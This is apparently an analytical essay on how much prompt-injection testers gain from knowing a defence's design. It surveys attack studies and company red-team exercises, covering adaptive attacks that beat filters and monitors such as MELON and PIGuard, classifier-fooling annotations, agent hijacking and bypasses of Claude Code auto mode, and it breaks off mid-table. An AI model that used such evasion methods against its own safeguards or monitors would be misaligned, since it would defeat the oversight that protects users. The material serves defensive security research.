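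An earlier draft, Swire (2001), *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. A trespasser may fall into it once, but anyone who survives can tell others where it is. Concealment works best against a first attack and loses its value if attackers can easily return and learn each time. The owner can restore the surprise by filling in old pits and digging new ones at random. Using a new random marker for each email has the same effect, but rewriting the system prompt leaves most of the defenses unchanged.

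*Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) describes a variable in Swire's model, L, for how much an attacker learns from each attempt. Swire ranks L as high or low without giving it a number. A hidden camera keeps L low because an intruder may never notice it. For the email assistant, L depends on what the sender can see. A criminal learns little from a failure if the assistant discards suspicious mail silently, but can easily use each email to test the filter if the assistant sends a rejection notice.

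In an exchange preserved in Aitel (2004), *Re: Security & Obscurity*, the security researcher Dave Aitel objected to this emphasis on first attacks because an attacker can run any program as often as necessary. Swire replied that this isn't always possible, for example when the program runs on someone else's system. Both points apply to the email assistant. The company's prompt and settings exist only on its own system, but anyone can rent the same model, and perhaps download the same filter, and practise on a copy. Keeping these shared parts secret from a tester therefore achieves almost nothing. The parts unique to the company are more useful to an attacker, and hiding them may delay an attack.

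Swire concludes that secrecy suits organisations that can identify their own defenders and order improvements, as an army can. Public disclosure is more useful when the defenders are scattered and nobody can inform them without also informing attackers. A company that hires a tester is more like the army, because it knows who the tester is and controls the assistant's settings. It can therefore get much of the benefit of disclosure without telling the public.

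Some evidence suggests that the size of the audience matters. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on software flaws that were disclosed to everyone with attacks on flaws that were disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the potential targets. But the study concerns specific flaws, which are more immediately useful to a criminal than a description of a filter.

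### Anderson's symmetry

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, Ross Anderson (2002) used a standard model of software reliability to show that secrecy can hinder testers and attackers equally. In this model, software becomes more reliable as testers find and remove flaws. After *t* hours of testing, new flaws turn up at a rate of roughly *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on the initial quality of the code. If secrecy makes every flaw λ times harder to find, testers do only 1/λ as much effective testing and leave more flaws behind, but attackers also need λ times as long to find what is left. These effects cancel, so the attackers' success rate is still roughly *K*/*t*.

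The result assumes that both sides get the same information, but a company that briefs its testers in private informs only one side. Suppose that inside information makes anyone five times faster at finding flaws in the email assistant, that testers work for 1,000 hours, and that *K* is 1. Anderson's formula then gives the average time an attacker needs to find a flaw.

| | Attackers never get the details | Attackers get the details |
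|---|---|---|
| Uninformed testers | 1,000 hours | 200 hours |
| Informed testers | 5,000 hours | 1,000 hours |

Informing the testers makes the assistant five times harder to attack in either column. In this idealised model, informing them can't leave the company worse off, because even if they leak the details, attackers need 1,000 hours, the same as if the company had told nobody and nothing had leaked.

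Anderson stressed in a later version of the argument, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, that real systems depart from the model. One departure seems especially relevant to language models. A system might have a million flaws, each so obscure that finding it would take a billion hours on average. An attacker needs only one flaw and would find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours would find about 1,000 flaws, or 0.1% of the total, and would almost certainly miss the one that the attacker finds. Similarly, an attacker can phrase an email in an enormous number of ways, and if many of them mislead the assistant, removing them one at a time hardly slows the attacker down.

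Anderson also noted that after one person has tested a program until it appears very reliable, a different tester may quickly find several bugs. Much the same happened with Data Sentinel.

### Can the company fix what the tester finds?

The results in the table depend on the company fixing every flaw its testers find. Penetration testers usually assume this too, since their clients pay for a list of things to fix. If the company can't fix a flaw, finding it doesn't make the assistant any harder to attack, and any leaked details only make attackers faster.

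Suppose a tester finds that the code checks the recipients of new messages but not of forwarded ones. A developer adds the missing check, and it applies to every forwarded message, regardless of the wording of the email that prompted it. The tester can confirm the fix in an afternoon.

Suppose the tester finds that an email written as a routine request from the accounts department gets the model to forward the price list. The company can add a warning to the system prompt or train the filter on the email. Either measure may stop this email and others like it, but nobody can say exactly which ones. The company can't retrain a model that it rents, but it can report the problem to the developer and wait for a fix.

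Even retraining the model may not solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues tested StruQ, which trains a model on examples of prompt injection, and their attack succeeded in every case. They compare this with earlier research on image recognition, where training against a fixed set of attacks also failed. Generating new attacks during training did help there, but only against the types of attack that the training covered. Liu and colleagues had trained Data Sentinel in much this way.

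Retraining a filter has a different drawback. Many of the emails that got past the filters in Nasr and colleagues' tests looked harmless, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked many more legitimate messages. A company might reasonably decide not to use such a strict filter.

Companies don't always repair ordinary software flaws either. Anderson cites a study in which IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time someone reported them. He also describes a vendor that spent a nine-month grace period arguing about which department was to blame. But these companies knew how to fix the bugs, or could have found out. A weakness in a trained model may have no complete repair.

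The tester's discovery can still be valuable, because the company can often prevent the harm without fixing the model's weakness. It could require an employee's approval before the assistant forwards any attachment, or remove the assistant's access to the price list. Malicious emails would still manipulate the model just as easily, but they would achieve less. To recommend such a change, the tester needs to know which emails manipulate the model, which permissions the assistant has, and where the code enforces those permissions.

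Sometimes no acceptable change exists. If the sales staff need the assistant to send price lists to customers all day, asking for approval each time would defeat its purpose. The company then has to accept the risk or withdraw the feature. If it keeps the feature, the tester's report contains an attack that may keep working for months, and the company should guard that report at least as carefully as the prompt.

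## How much more do informed testers find?

The case for explaining the defences assumes that testers who understand them will find more. Most of the evidence comes from attack programs, in which a language model writes an injection, receives a report of what happened and writes another. Programs suit this kind of experiment because researchers can run the same one with and without a description of the defence. None of the main experiments compared what similar groups of human testers found with and without such a description.

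### Twelve defences and what their attackers received

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported attacks on 12 published defences. Ten protect against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model misbehave. The developers of most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

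For each defence, Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they thought most likely to work, so the attackers did not all receive the same information. Two programs did most of the automated work. In the search program, a language model proposed eight injections at a time, a second model rated how close each had come to working, and the first model tried to improve on the earlier attempts. The program could make up to 800 attempts per scenario. The other program used reinforcement learning, which adjusts the attacking model's parameters towards whatever scores well. This attacking model was given the method section of the paper that had introduced the defence. Its scores came partly from the target model's output probabilities, which show how close the target was to producing the attacker's text even when it produced something else.

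| Prompt injection defence | Kind of protection | What the attacking program received | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Prompt | The system's responses | Above 95% of scenarios |
| StruQ | Training | Method section, scores from output probabilities | Every case tried |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | The system's responses | 96% of scenarios |
| Protect AI, Prompt Guard, Model Armor | Filter | Responses, the filter's score and its verdict | 90% of scenarios or more |
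| PIGuard | Filter | Responses, the filter's score and its verdict | 71% of scenarios |
| Data Sentinel | Secret knowledge | Method section, scores from output probabilities | Every case tried |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | Responses, then also the paper and code | 76%, then 95% of scenarios |

(Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The filter figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro as the protected model.)

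The rows differ in their benchmarks and attack methods as well as in what the attacker received, so they can't show how much the information helped. However, Google's commercial filter Model Armor, the only one of the four filters whose design is not public, failed in 90% of scenarios. Protect AI, which anyone can download and inspect, failed in the same share. The search program received both filters' scores after every attempt, so knowing the design might not have helped it much more.

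Reading about a defence was not always enough to beat it. Against Data Sentinel, the attacking model had the method section from the start, but its first attempts all scored badly. It then found a few texts that partly worked and rapidly refined them into one that exploited details of how the defence worked. Nasr and colleagues saw attacks improve more smoothly against other defences.

### What secrecy was worth to MELON

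MELON is the only defence that Nasr and colleagues attacked with the same program before and after telling the program how the defence worked, so this comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of that knowledge.

MELON runs the model twice. If it protected the email assistant, the model would first handle an employee's request as usual, reading the mail while MELON recorded every tool call. MELON would then run the model again, replacing the employee's request with a standard one to summarise what the tools returned. Suppose the model tried to send a price list to an outside address in both runs. The employee's request couldn't explain the second attempt, because it was missing from that run, so MELON would attribute the attempt to an instruction in the mail and raise an alarm. The method assumes that the attacker doesn't know about the substitute request.

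Nasr and colleagues tested MELON on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated tasks for agents. The figures below are for Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta.

| Attacker | Success with no defence | Success against MELON |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed attack supplied with AgentDojo | 35% | 23% |
| Search program, told nothing about MELON | 100% | 76% |
| Search program, given MELON's paper and code | – | 95% |

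The uninformed program succeeded when some of its injections happened to trigger the harmful action in the first run only. When the program had the paper and code, it soon found a general strategy for exploiting the difference between the runs.

Secrecy therefore made a difference of 19 percentage points, or about 15 of the 80 scenarios. Allowing only for sampling error, the true gap could be anywhere from about 8 to 30 points. Nasr and colleagues also warn that their search results vary a good deal between runs.

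How much the 19-point difference matters depends on what a company wants to learn from the test. MELON stopped 24% of attacks by the uninformed program and 5% of attacks by the informed one, so it lost about four-fifths of its protection against a persistent attacker once the attacker was told how it worked. But the uninformed program had already beaten MELON in 80% of the scenarios where the informed one did (76 out of 95). A company that wanted to know only whether MELON could be beaten would have found out without telling the tester anything. It would have been less likely to learn why, which it needs to know to choose a better defence.

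The uninformed program also had up to 800 attempts at each scenario. A person who tests three combinations a day would make far fewer, and might do little better than the fixed attack's 23%. In the scenarios it broke, the informed program needed a median of only 13 attempts, compared with 14 when there was no defence. For a tester with a few dozen attempts, the documents could easily make a difference of more than 19 points, though nobody has measured this directly.

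### A contest for uninformed people

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote text for an agent to read, watched its reasoning and tool calls as it worked, and learned whether the attack had succeeded. They did not know that some of the agents had defences, but together they beat every challenge.

For each defence, the organisers ran the same scenario with and without it. The table shows the share of submissions that succeeded in the MELON scenario.

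| Model | With MELON | No defence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking on | 0.4% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | 2.1% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5, low effort | 2.4% | 1.9% |

In the first row, MELON raised the average number of submissions per success from 9 to 250. A crowd can make 250 submissions quickly, though one person would take much longer. The 0.0% must be rounded, since somebody eventually beat that challenge too.

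These rates are rough, and with some other defences they went up. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without Prompt Guard and 23.8% with it. A filter that removes attacks is unlikely to make attacking easier, so the rise probably has another cause. The two challenges may have drawn different people. The contest also rewarded the shortest successful text, so contestants who had found one that worked had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions. The fall with MELON is large and appears in five of the six rows, but the same causes probably affected its exact size.

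On 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the search program attempted, the contestants as a group succeeded in all 29 and the program in 69%. The program, unlike the contestants, had received the filters' scores. The group's higher success rate doesn't show that this information is useless, because hundreds of people made attempts while the program ran once. Of the three individuals who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program.

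Nasr and colleagues advise AI companies to give human testers the details of every defence, but the contest could not test this advice because no contestants had those details. Nasr and colleagues argue that failed attacks can never prove that a defence works, and are persuasive only if the attackers had every advantage. If all 500 contestants had failed, the organisers would not have known whether the defence was strong or the contestants lacked one useful fact. For the same reason, Nasr and colleagues advise academics who invent defences to spend time attacking them by hand, and to publish the code with an easy way for others to attack them too.

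### Coding assistants that read the defence

*Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a 2025 workshop paper, used AI coding assistants such as Claude Code to do the tester's job of reading a defence's source code. The assistants read the code of three defences, Data Sentinel, MELON and DRIFT, picked out hidden prompts and assumptions, and wrote attacks in ordinary language tailored to what they found. DRIFT uses a language model to plan the agent's actions in advance and check any departures from the plan.

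According to the paper's abstract, attack success rose by up to 50–60%, but the abstract doesn't give the starting rate. For a defence that had let through 20% of attacks, the new rate could be as high as 80% if the figure means percentage points, or 32% if it means a relative increase. Either way, it is the largest increase, not the typical one. The increase also can't be attributed to reading the code alone, because the assistants wrote new attacks as well.

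The experiment is more informative about how much time testers need to learn about the defenses. If reading the documents would take a tester three of ten days, an assistant that finds the relevant prompts and assumptions in an hour would free most of that time for attacks.

### Scores and other feedback

Live feedback is a different kind of help from documents, and its results are mixed. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built an attacking program that is not told which defence it faces. It has a general description of the main types of defence, and after each attempt it receives only the number of user requests on which the injection worked. It writes six injections for each target and keeps the best.

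The standard fixed attack never succeeded against PIGuard with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, while the uninformed program succeeded in 28.0% of 389 cases. When Ma and colleagues gave the program PIGuard's scores and told it whether the filter had stopped each failed injection or the agent had ignored it, the success rate fell to 23.4%. They explain that the program concentrated on getting past the filter, and its rewritten injections became worse at directing the agent.

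The drop amounts to about 18 cases, and Ma and colleagues ran each configuration once. Replacing the language model that wrote the injections moved the rate by up to three points, so a drop of less than five points is weak evidence that scores do harm, though it is better evidence that they don't automatically help. Information about the attacker's actual goal was more useful in at least one setting. When the program learned which user requests an injection had worked on, not just how many, its success on travel-booking tasks rose from 8.6% to 15.7%.

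A tester of the email assistant could make the same mistake. Rewording an email might lower the filter's score from 0.97 to 0.79, just under the threshold, but make the email so vague that the model doesn't act on it. Showing the tester both the score and whether the model obeyed would reveal the problem immediately. People may also be better than this program at keeping both aims in mind.

The search program that Nasr and colleagues used had PIGuard's scores too, and it succeeded in 71% of scenarios. The gap between 71% and 23.4% can't be attributed to the scores, because that program also attacked a different model and could make 800 attempts.

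*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found much larger gains when attackers had both documents and feedback. The attacks were web page pop-ups that tried to make an agent download a file, enter a password or grant a permission. One attacker knew nothing about the defence and used a standard pop-up. The other had a description of what the defence inspects, its prompts and its decision rules, but not its code or weights. This attacker could also try up to ten versions of each page, with feedback from the defence after each one.

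They tested two kinds of agent, one that sees only screenshots and one that also receives a list of the page's buttons and fields. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent completed the harmful action.

| Defence and agent | Uninformed, standard pop-up | Informed, up to ten versions |
|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard, screenshots and page elements | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| SnapGuard, screenshots only | 24.3% | 78.3% |
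| In-context examples, screenshots only | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| DeAction, screenshots only | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| DeAction, screenshots and page elements | 70.4% | 74.1% |

The SnapGuard filter measures properties of the screenshot and looks for telltale phrases. DeAction checks each proposed action against the user's task. The in-context examples are part of a prompt and show the agent how to reason about suspicious content.

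For the other 16 combinations of defence and agent, the standard pop-up already worked at least 87% of the time, so knowing more about the defence could not have helped testers much. A company using one of those defences could discover its weakness without telling testers how the defence works. SnapGuard is more worrying, because an uninformed test would have made it look effective.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the description from the effects of the feedback and the ten attempts. Zhang and colleagues did not test an attacker who made ten attempts without the description, and such an attacker might have done nearly as well.

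### Skill and effort

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) varied information, skill and effort separately. For each attack, 16 AI agents worked together, sharing notes and copying one another's best attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, the agents tried to make the target model call a tool unrelated to the user's request. The researchers switched off all filters and other protections outside the model.

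In one comparison, the attackers could read the target's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. In another, a stronger model carried out the attacks. The table shows how many of the 100 scenarios the attackers broke within 150 attempts.

| Target | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, reasoning hidden | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, reasoning visible | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, reasoning hidden |
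|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89 | 91 | 97 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30 | 32 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27 | 39 | 66 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 8 | 13 |

Seeing the reasoning helped a little against every target, although two of the four differences are too small to be meaningful. Using a better attacker helped more in every row. More attempts also helped a lot. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked a copy of itself, it broke 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and 34 within the full 320.

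If a company hires one contractor for a black-box test and another for a white-box test, the difference in their findings will partly reflect differences between the contractors. Similarly, if the uninformed test is short and the informed test is long, the difference in findings will partly reflect the extra time.

Kurakin and colleagues also varied what the attackers knew about earlier successes. They had compiled a library of strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the target, the library raised the weaker attacker's total from 9 scenarios to 27, but the stronger attacker's only from 65 to 66. When the stronger attacker instead started with an empty library and added its own successes as it went, it broke 95 scenarios.

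If people behave like the programs, reports from previous tests would help an inexperienced tester much more than an expert. An expert would gain more from having enough time on the system to apply what worked in early scenarios to later ones. Both points are guesses based on how programs behave, but they are easy to act on.

### When the attacker knows the permission rules

Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because attacks in most of the scenarios they chose would have been bound to fail. Their figures are therefore weak evidence of what an informed tester would find in an architectural defence.

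*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tests one such defence, Progent, which uses ordinary code to check every tool call against permission rules and decide whether to allow it. But a language model writes those rules to suit the user's request and can widen them during the task. Narisetty and colleagues knew this and wrote an injection to persuade that model to permit the harmful action.

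Writing the injection specifically for Progent didn't make it more successful. A standard attack succeeded in 25.8% of cases on average without Progent and 4.2% with it, while the injection written for Progent succeeded in 2.6%. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that making the harmful action sound routine to the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to carry it out. Ma and colleagues' program had much the same difficulty with PIGuard. When a single text has to both satisfy the defence and direct the agent, improving it for one purpose can make it worse for the other.

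The test was small. It used a 7-billion-parameter model as the agent and a single handwritten attack template, and in one of the three groups of tasks no attack succeeded even without Progent. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same approach, though they are open about these limits. They also report that Progent reduced the share of users' tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

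A larger test by Ma and colleagues, which used an uninformed attacker, provides some support. CaMeL, a defence that tracks where the contents of each tool call came from, let through fewer than 2% of attacks on all five models they tried. With GPT-4o-mini, it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 66.7% to 26.3%.

Neither experiment tested an attack that reaches its goal using only actions the rules already allow, which is where knowing the rules should help a tester most. Narisetty and colleagues describe this attack as the next one to run. It might make the email assistant send the price list to an approved recipient who should not have it. A tester with the list of approved recipients could look for such cases directly instead of having to guess who was on it.

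### Weights and training records

The best-known attack that needs weight-level access is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient). At each step it uses gradients to pick promising changes to single tokens, tries many of them and keeps the best. It doesn't always outperform methods that work without the weights. Nasr and colleagues tried GCG and reinforcement learning against RPO, a prompt designed to stop jailbreaks. GCG succeeded 96% of the time, and reinforcement learning, which doesn't need the weights, succeeded 98% of the time. Ma and colleagues cite work by Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr in which a search that used only text also outperformed GCG on AgentDojo.

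Besides the final weights, an auditor can receive copies of the model saved at intervals while the developer was training it to resist injections. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) introduces Checkpoint-GCG, an attack that uses these copies. It starts on an early copy, which has little resistance, and uses each result as the starting point for attacking the next copy until it reaches the finished model. It succeeded up to 100% of the time against models trained with StruQ and up to 96% against models trained with SecAlign, a related method.

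This comparison controls for effort better than most because Checkpoint-GCG and standard GCG used the same weights and the same total number of steps. On 20 varied examples with a SecAlign-trained model, Checkpoint-GCG succeeded on 16 (80%) and standard GCG on three (15%). The saved copies of the model accounted for most of the difference. Twenty examples is a small sample, but a gap of 13 is unlikely to be due to chance.

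An ordinary criminal would not have those copies, so the 80% success rate doesn't measure the danger to users. It does show the developer that successful attacks exist and that standard GCG had missed most of them. The company with the email assistant rents its model and can't commission such an audit itself, but it can ask the developer whether anyone has carried one out, and with what access.

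## What happened when AI companies opened their defences to outside testers?

Outside testers, unlike attack programs, have to negotiate for access and persuade companies to fix problems. The best evidence about them comes from tests of commercial products that Anthropic and OpenAI have described since 2025. The earliest of these tests involved two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the American standards agency NIST, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both worked with the companies under voluntary agreements.

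### Live scores and unprotected models at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes about a year of work, including tests of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to catch jailbreaks. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. CAISI and UK AISI attacked several versions of the filters, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release.

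Anthropic gave the testers prototypes of filters that were not yet in service. It also gave them models with protection ranging from none to the full set, so that they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to increasingly strong protection. The testers received a description of how the safeguards fitted together, a record of known weaknesses, and the detailed policy on which requests to block, and they could see the classifiers' scores as they worked. For the email assistant, this access would be level 4 with some internal records added. Anthropic doesn't mention sharing source code or weights.

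Anthropic gives five examples of what the testers found. Several involve a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for many different harmful requests.

| Finding | Prompt injection? | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|
| False annotations that got text past early classifiers | Yes | Patched the weaknesses |
| A universal jailbreak that encoded harmful conversations | No | Restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack |
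| Requests disguised with ciphers and similar tricks | No | Improved the detection of disguised content |
| Universal jailbreaks tailored to Anthropic's own defences | No | Made targeted improvements to the filters |
| An automated system that turned a weak universal jailbreak into an effective one | No | Was still using the result to improve the safeguards in September 2025 |

The false annotations worked because the classifier was a model that read the attacker's text. If the email assistant's filter is a language model, it has the same weakness, so this finding applies to the assistant more directly than the other four do.

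Anthropic says that deeper access led to more sophisticated discoveries and that the documents saved the testers from "searching blindly". This is plausible but untested, because nobody gave a similar team the same amount of time without the documents. Inside information probably helped most with the jailbreaks tailored to Anthropic's defences and least with the ciphers, since an outsider might try a cipher against any filter. Anthropic also runs public bug bounties, and finds that they produce many varied reports while expert teams find subtler problems. It gives no counts, and the two groups differ in skill as well as in what they know.

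Anthropic doesn't report how often any of these attacks worked before and after the repairs. The best sign that the findings mattered is that Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response to one of them (second row of the table), which a company is unlikely to do over a trivial flaw.

### UK AISI and OpenAI's monitor

From May 2025, UK AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and run code for a user. Here too the attacker was the user. In July, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) publicly described the main safeguard. A fast classifier picked out anything related to biology, and a second model reasoned about whether the text was safe to show. In OpenAI's own tests, the second model caught 84% of the harmful examples in a deliberately difficult set.

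According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), UK AISI received prototypes of the safeguards, models with some of their guardrails removed, and internal policy guidance. It could also have particular protections switched off and read the monitor's chain of thought, which, unlike a score, can show where the monitor's reasoning went wrong. OpenAI's staff met the testers about once a week and built special configurations for them as results came in.

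UK AISI filed more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product's code and how it enforced its policies, and trained its classifiers further. Some reports described configuration flaws that let harmful content into or out of the product without triggering moderation. A tester with only a copy of the monitor could not have found these flaws, even with full documentation, because the content never reached the monitor.

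OpenAI cautions that real attackers would not have the testers' private tools or design details, and that it had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Some of the failures UK AISI found would therefore be much harder for a malicious user to reproduce. OpenAI reports that by the end of the most intensive period of testing, developing a universal attack on the full system took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. Those flags would probably have got a real attacker's account banned before the attack was finished.

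The caveat is fair, and it also shows how an informed test can produce evidence about uninformed attackers. OpenAI turned the bans off but still counted the flags, so it learned that an attack existed and roughly how noticeable developing it would be. If OpenAI had left the bans on, UK AISI might have lost its accounts before finishing an attack, and OpenAI would not have known whether one existed. A bank gets similar evidence when it helps testers who are stuck and records where they needed help.

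Bans would protect the email assistant much less. Someone who sends it a malicious email has no account to lose and can use a new address each time.

Both government bodies have confirmed the work but published almost nothing about what they found. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* acknowledges that it had access to "non-public tooling and safeguard details" and refers readers to the companies' posts. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) does the same. The companies therefore chose which findings to describe. Even UK AISI's opinion that OpenAI's safeguards had become substantially stronger comes from OpenAI's account.

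### How CAISI took over ChatGPT Agent

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 is closer to the email assistant problem, because the victim was the user. CAISI found two new flaws in the product's conventional software. At first it thought they were useless to an attacker because of other security measures. It then combined them with agent hijacking, which NIST classes as a type of indirect prompt injection, and the combination got past several AI-based protections.

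The full attack worked about half the time. It could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer the agent was using for that session and impersonate the user on other websites they had logged into. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report.

CAISI seems to have had little inside information. OpenAI mentions only early access to the product, which helped the team understand the architecture before it attacked the released version. The same post lists many private materials, but those were for UK AISI's biological work. OpenAI may have told CAISI more than it reports, but going by its post, CAISI knew about as much as a level 2 tester and had worked out some of that itself.

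By the time of the release, anyone could read about the main protections against prompt injection in the system card. They included training, filters, user confirmation and limits on network access. The card also reported that, without the other protections, the model ignored irrelevant instructions in the visual browser in 95% of cases but resisted only 67% of attacks that tried to make it fetch sensitive data. OpenAI had hired several cybersecurity organisations to try prompt injection before release, and withheld the details of their attacks to avoid "providing a roadmap for future attackers".

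A skilled team found a serious weakness without seeing the filter's scores or the text of its rules, even though other professionals had already looked for weaknesses. Documents might still have saved CAISI time, for example by showing sooner how the two software flaws could be useful. OpenAI doesn't report how long the work took or how many attempts the 50% is based on.

The repair was probably quick partly because the attack needed several flaws at once. Fixing any one of them would stop it, so OpenAI could correct ordinary code even if the model could still be hijacked. OpenAI doesn't specify which part it repaired.

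### A filter with a published design

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user to approve each risky command. Auto mode replaces most of those requests with filters. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explained the design publicly, so attackers could read it too.

The filter for incoming text adds a warning to anything that looks like an injection. The filter for actions sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not what the agent has read or how it explains itself. An attacker's text therefore can't reach this filter directly, the way the false annotations reached Anthropic's earlier classifiers. It can still influence the agent, whose actions the filter judges.

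Anthropic also described which actions skip the action filter, how the filter interprets a user's permission, and the categories of its more than twenty default blocking rules. A command in the product prints the rules in full. These disclosures cover most of level 3. Crosley's *What the Claude Code Source Leak Reveals* recounts how a packaging error in the same month also exposed the program's source code.

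The article included unflattering results. The action filter missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders and 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic had tuned the filter mainly to catch such overreach and honest mistakes, and less to catch deliberate attacks.

Anthropic then paid for outside tests, which it reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Apollo Research, a British safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of attacks that had worked, and withheld another set. Anthropic improved the filter mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public.

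When Apollo tried the attacks it had kept back, the improved filter caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Because Anthropic never saw the kept-back attacks, the improvement can't come only from blocking particular examples Anthropic had seen. Neither CAISI's nor UK AISI's work produced a published measurement of this kind.

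### 720 attempts without a success

Anthropic commissioned a separate evaluation of prompt injection from Trajectory Labs, a security start-up. The firm's recruitment notice, *AI Red Teamer*, requires applicants to have jailbroken leading models, so the testers were presumably skilled. They wrote 72 scenarios in which an agent would encounter an indirect prompt injection, and ran each one ten times. Outside a test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

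Anthropic emphasises that it had not seen the attacks, so it could not prepare the filters for them. It says much less about what the testers knew of the filters. They could have read the published design, and Anthropic doesn't report giving them anything more. In any case, they had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that is missing from the results, so the attacks were not adapted to any model in the evaluation.

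That choice made the comparison with other companies' models fairer, but left very few attacks for auto mode to stop. Without the filters, the same attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. The difference between two successes and none could easily be chance, so the evaluation provides evidence about the models but hardly any about the filters.

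The attacks did work against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the coding agent Codex. They succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's own filter, Auto-review, so the filter cut successful attacks by about 70%. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both products and left out the protections built into the companies' browser extensions, so the figures don't fully describe either product.

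### How low could the true rate be?

Zero successes do not imply a success rate of zero. Suppose each attempt has the same probability *p* of success, independently of the others. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper bound, at 95% confidence, is the value of *p* that would make this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With 720 attempts, *p* is about 0.4%. A shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of attempts, which gives almost the same answer.

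But the ten runs of each scenario are not independent, because they use the same injection and task. If the first run fails, the other nine probably will too. In the extreme case, where each scenario works either every time or never, those nine runs add no information, so the evaluation amounts to 72 attempts and the upper bound rises to about 4%.

Suppose 3% of the scenarios Trajectory Labs could have written would work every time and the rest would never work. A random set of 72 would contain none of the working ones about 11% of the time (0.97⁷²). Anthropic would then have seen 720 failures even though the true success rate was 3% of attempts, about seven times the lower of the two bounds. Real scenarios fall somewhere between the extremes, so the 0.4% bound is too optimistic by an unknown amount.

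Both bounds apply only to attacks like those in the sample, such as another batch that the same people prepared in the same way against the same older model. Anthropic could do ten thousand more runs of the 72 scenarios and learn nothing about an attacker who studied auto mode and designed an attack for it.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, made a similar point the day after the announcement. He accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to approve actions all day, but wanted more independent confirmation of the result on prompt injection. He also described an attack, carried out through a malicious software package, that he did not think any version of auto mode could stop.

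### Attacks made for auto mode

Successful attacks appeared within weeks. *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code*, by the pseudonymous researcher veganmosfet, reports ten trials with auto mode at its default settings. In six, Opus 5 downloaded and ran untrusted code from the researcher's server, and the filter blocked the other four. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), Johann Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi, wanted to see whether the reported zero success rate for attacks would hold against a targeted one. He got his own code to run on a user's computer when the user had only asked for a summary of a web page.

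The ranges in the table are the true success rates that are compatible with each result at 95% confidence.

| Test against Opus 5 in auto mode | Successes | Compatible success rates |
|---|---|---|
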